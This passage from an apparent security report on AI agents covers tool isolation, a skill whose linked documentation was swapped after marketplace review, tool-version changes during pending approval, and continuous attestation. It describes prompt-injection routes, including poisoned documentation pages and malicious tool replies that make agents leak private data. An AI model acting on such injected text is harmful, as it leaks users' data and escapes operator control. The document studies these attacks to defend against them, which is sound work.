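The proof does not depend on detecting leaks, but it does assume that copies can communicate only through the broker and that the clean process contains no user data. It also assumes that the operating system kernel, the broker, the signature check and the policy are all correct, and that file names and other details of the call contain no secrets. The proof does not cover timing, so a tool could still leak information through how long it takes. Running the copies one after another reduced one such timing channel from about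 40 bits per second to at most 0.61.

Somebody also has to label the documents and decide which destinations may receive each label. If a salary sheet has the wrong label, the system will release it. The method controls only disclosure, so it would not stop a tool from sending a harmful command that contains no private data, such as an order to delete something. When a tool runs on its publisher's server, the host cannot copy it, so the system treats each reply as if it may contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive. This can block harmless actions.

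In 780 calls, four official MCP servers gave the same output with germline execution as without it, except for the time shown by a clock tool. The median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. A tool that keeps its notes only in memory would lose them after each call, so its developer would have to store them through the broker.

### A link whose target changed

A reviewer can check only what exists at the time of the review. In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated this with a skill that stayed the same while a web page it linked to changed. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traces the account of this demonstration to *The Story of Skills*, a 22 June report by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR.

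AIR presented its skill as a way to create a landing page for a business with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill's setup instructions sent the agent to documentation at an address that contained the product's name but belonged to AIR. After the skill passed review and entered a public marketplace, AIR changed the documentation. The skill itself stayed the same, so its digest would still have matched. Tying approval to exact text, as Cursor did after CVE-2025-54136, would not have helped for the same reason.

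Hoppe independently corroborated some of this account by examining the skill's file, the request to add it to the marketplace and the review on GitHub, and found the file still available on 23 September. Hoppe also points out that honest skills refer agents to documentation in much the same way. Only the address in this skill was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know Google's real one to notice.

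AIR's figures for the skill's reach are less certain. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner and reportedly reached 26,000 agents*, AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. AIR also says every scanner it tried marked the skill as safe. The changed page did no serious harm because AIR designed it to collect only the user's email address.

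The Hacker News (2026) notes that the 26,000 figure, the corporate accounts and the claim that AIR could have taken full control of every agent all come from AIR, which was launching its own skill marketplace. But it accepts that the method works, because the scanners AIR named examine only the package a publisher submits. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR has also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. That figure also comes from AIR, and an unverified source is not necessarily malicious.

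The Hacker News advises organisations to get skills from a single source they control, pin versions, recheck skills when anything changes, and give agents as few privileges as possible. Fewer privileges would have reduced the damage a malicious page could do.

The draft paper *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific defence for AI systems that look up outside documents. The system's operator signs a list of approved sources, which can include addresses and digests of document collections. While the system runs, software inside the protected machine blocks or reports connections to any source not on the list.

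The runtime check compares an agent's connections with a list of approved addresses, so it would stop the agent from following a link to an unlisted site. It would not detect new text at an approved address, because it doesn't check what the address returns. A reviewer who mistook AIR's address for Google's might also have approved it.

### When a tool changes before a call runs

A tool call may wait for a person's approval, or the harness may retry it after a lost connection. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies what happens if the program behind the tool changes in the meantime.

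GitHub's own MCP server, for example, creates private repositories by default in version 1.4 but public ones in version 1.3. A model that has read the version 1.4 definition can reasonably leave out the privacy setting when requesting a private repository. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 while the user is deciding whether to approve the request, the approved request will create a public repository. Nobody has altered the request, but an MCP request contains only the tool's name and arguments, not the version of the definition that the model read.

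Kim and Kang reproduced this kind of change with a hosted model and a test tool. In all 12 cases where they updated the tool while a call was waiting, the call had the new version's effect. A harness that compared tool definitions would catch only some changes. For example, two releases of a database tool had the same relevant definition, but the older one changed a database that was supposed to be read-only, while the newer one refused the same request.

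Their remedy is formation-consistent dispatch. When the model forms a call, the host records the definition the model read, the arguments, and the exact program and configuration behind the tool. It may also record one approved successor. From then on, the set of programs that may run the call can shrink but not grow:

allowed later ⊆ allowed earlier ⊆ allowed when the call was formed

The successor may run the call only after the operator has retired the original program and resolved any unfinished calls. The call's effects must also stay within what the user approved for that call. If requests could still reach a different program, a check just before the action confirms the program's identity.

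The host works out those effects using a reviewed profile, a set of rules for determining what a given request will do from a program's source code. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four tools and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes. The other three had reorganised source code, so the system did not judge them automatically.

In another test, a model formed six requests under version 1.4 of GitHub's server. Three asked explicitly for a private repository, and three left the setting out. The researchers then retired version 1.4, which left version 1.3 as the only replacement, and compared four rules:

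| Rule | Explicitly private requests completed | Requests without the setting completed | Requests that became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the exact original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the replacement for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow the replacement for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Pinning the exact version was just as safe, but it would have required the model to form all six requests again and get new approval. Formation-consistent dispatch required this for only three requests. The test was small, but its result follows directly from the two versions' different defaults.

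On one machine, recording and checking a call added well under a millisecond. In a deployment across three cloud machines, the median delay was about 10 milliseconds for calls made one at a time. With 32 calls in progress at once, the deployment handled 63 percent as many calls as an unprotected system.

The guarantee depends on the host, the gateway that routes calls, and the people who write the profiles. If a profile omits an effect, a successor could do something the user never approved. The method also does not check whether a call is a good idea. If hostile text leads the model to make a harmful call, the host will record and run it like any other.

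### Measuring again during the session

Formation-consistent dispatch protects individual tool calls. The *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, by Spina and colleagues, instead checks the protected machine repeatedly, because a SEV-SNP launch digest never changes after startup. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published the draft with two security companies in May 2026. Some of the people who wrote it had worked on the email filter prototype that repeated its measurements every 15 seconds. According to the draft, comments closed on 31 August and will inform the next revision.

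The framework divides evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware. The image layer covers the software that the operator intended to load, which the machine measures mostly at startup or when it starts a new container. The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards. By default, the machine checks every 60 seconds for changes to important kernel tables, unexpected kernel modules, newly loaded programs, unfamiliar processes and unapproved network connections.

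If a check fails, a key service can withdraw the keys that the machine needs to decrypt its data. A machine also fails if it sends no evidence for two intervals, or two minutes at the default setting. The organisation relying on the evidence can request an extra check at any time. Even so, an intruder who changes the kernel just after one check may have almost a minute before the next. The draft also recommends that a machine's credentials last no more than two or three intervals, since a compromised machine might otherwise keep using them.

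For AI systems, the framework hashes files containing system prompts and filter rules when the software loads them. But the 60-second checks do not include these hashes, so the machine does not measure an edited prompt file until the software loads it again.

None of the three layers inspects the model's context. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the framework's scope, and the runtime checks do not examine the content sent over permitted connections. An agent might read a web page that contains an instruction to send a customer list to a business partner whose address is on the approved list. Every check would pass because the kernel would be intact, the programs approved and the connection permitted. The text-recognition tool that leaked salary data could pass the checks for the same reason.

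The framework is also still a specification, and MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) lists testing its defences on a working implementation as future work. The threat model leaves physical attacks on the hardware to the cloud provider, so it offers no new protection against an attack like TEE.fail.

### Identical text, different behaviour

Even when nobody changes an agent's instructions, the agent may not act on them the same way each time. Ordinary software can also respond differently to the same request. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, a model sent a task manager a request for its list of tasks in a session that had none. After the model was reconnected to a different session, the same request returned somebody else's task. The host could prevent this by recording the session along with the request.

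This works because an ordinary program is largely predictable once its code, inputs and stored state are fixed. Germline execution relies on this predictability when it runs a tool twice with the same clock and random seed to check whether a private document changed the tool's requests.

An instruction file does not determine what the model will do, because the model reads it together with the user's request, earlier messages, tool replies and saved memory, which may include hostile text. A signed file might tell an agent to run the tests before it commits code. The agent may do so on Monday but skip them on Tuesday after reading a note that the tests are broken, even though the file has the same digest on both days.

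In one of Aun and colleagues' tests, a malicious tool hid private data in its reply so that the agent would pass it on. When the agent ran on Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, the data leaked in every repetition under the ordinary defences. It never leaked when the agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on. The researchers changed the model and the reasoning mode together, so the test doesn't show which one made the difference.

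Spina and colleagues also warn that a model's outputs can shift without a change to the code, for example through manipulated fine-tuning or prompt injection. Their draft leaves detecting these shifts to outside monitoring services and does not yet define a format for the results.

Kim and Kang's profiles can predict what a program will do when a request omits a privacy setting, because the program's source code has a rule for that case. An instruction file doesn't determine how much it will influence a model's output relative to everything else in the model's context.
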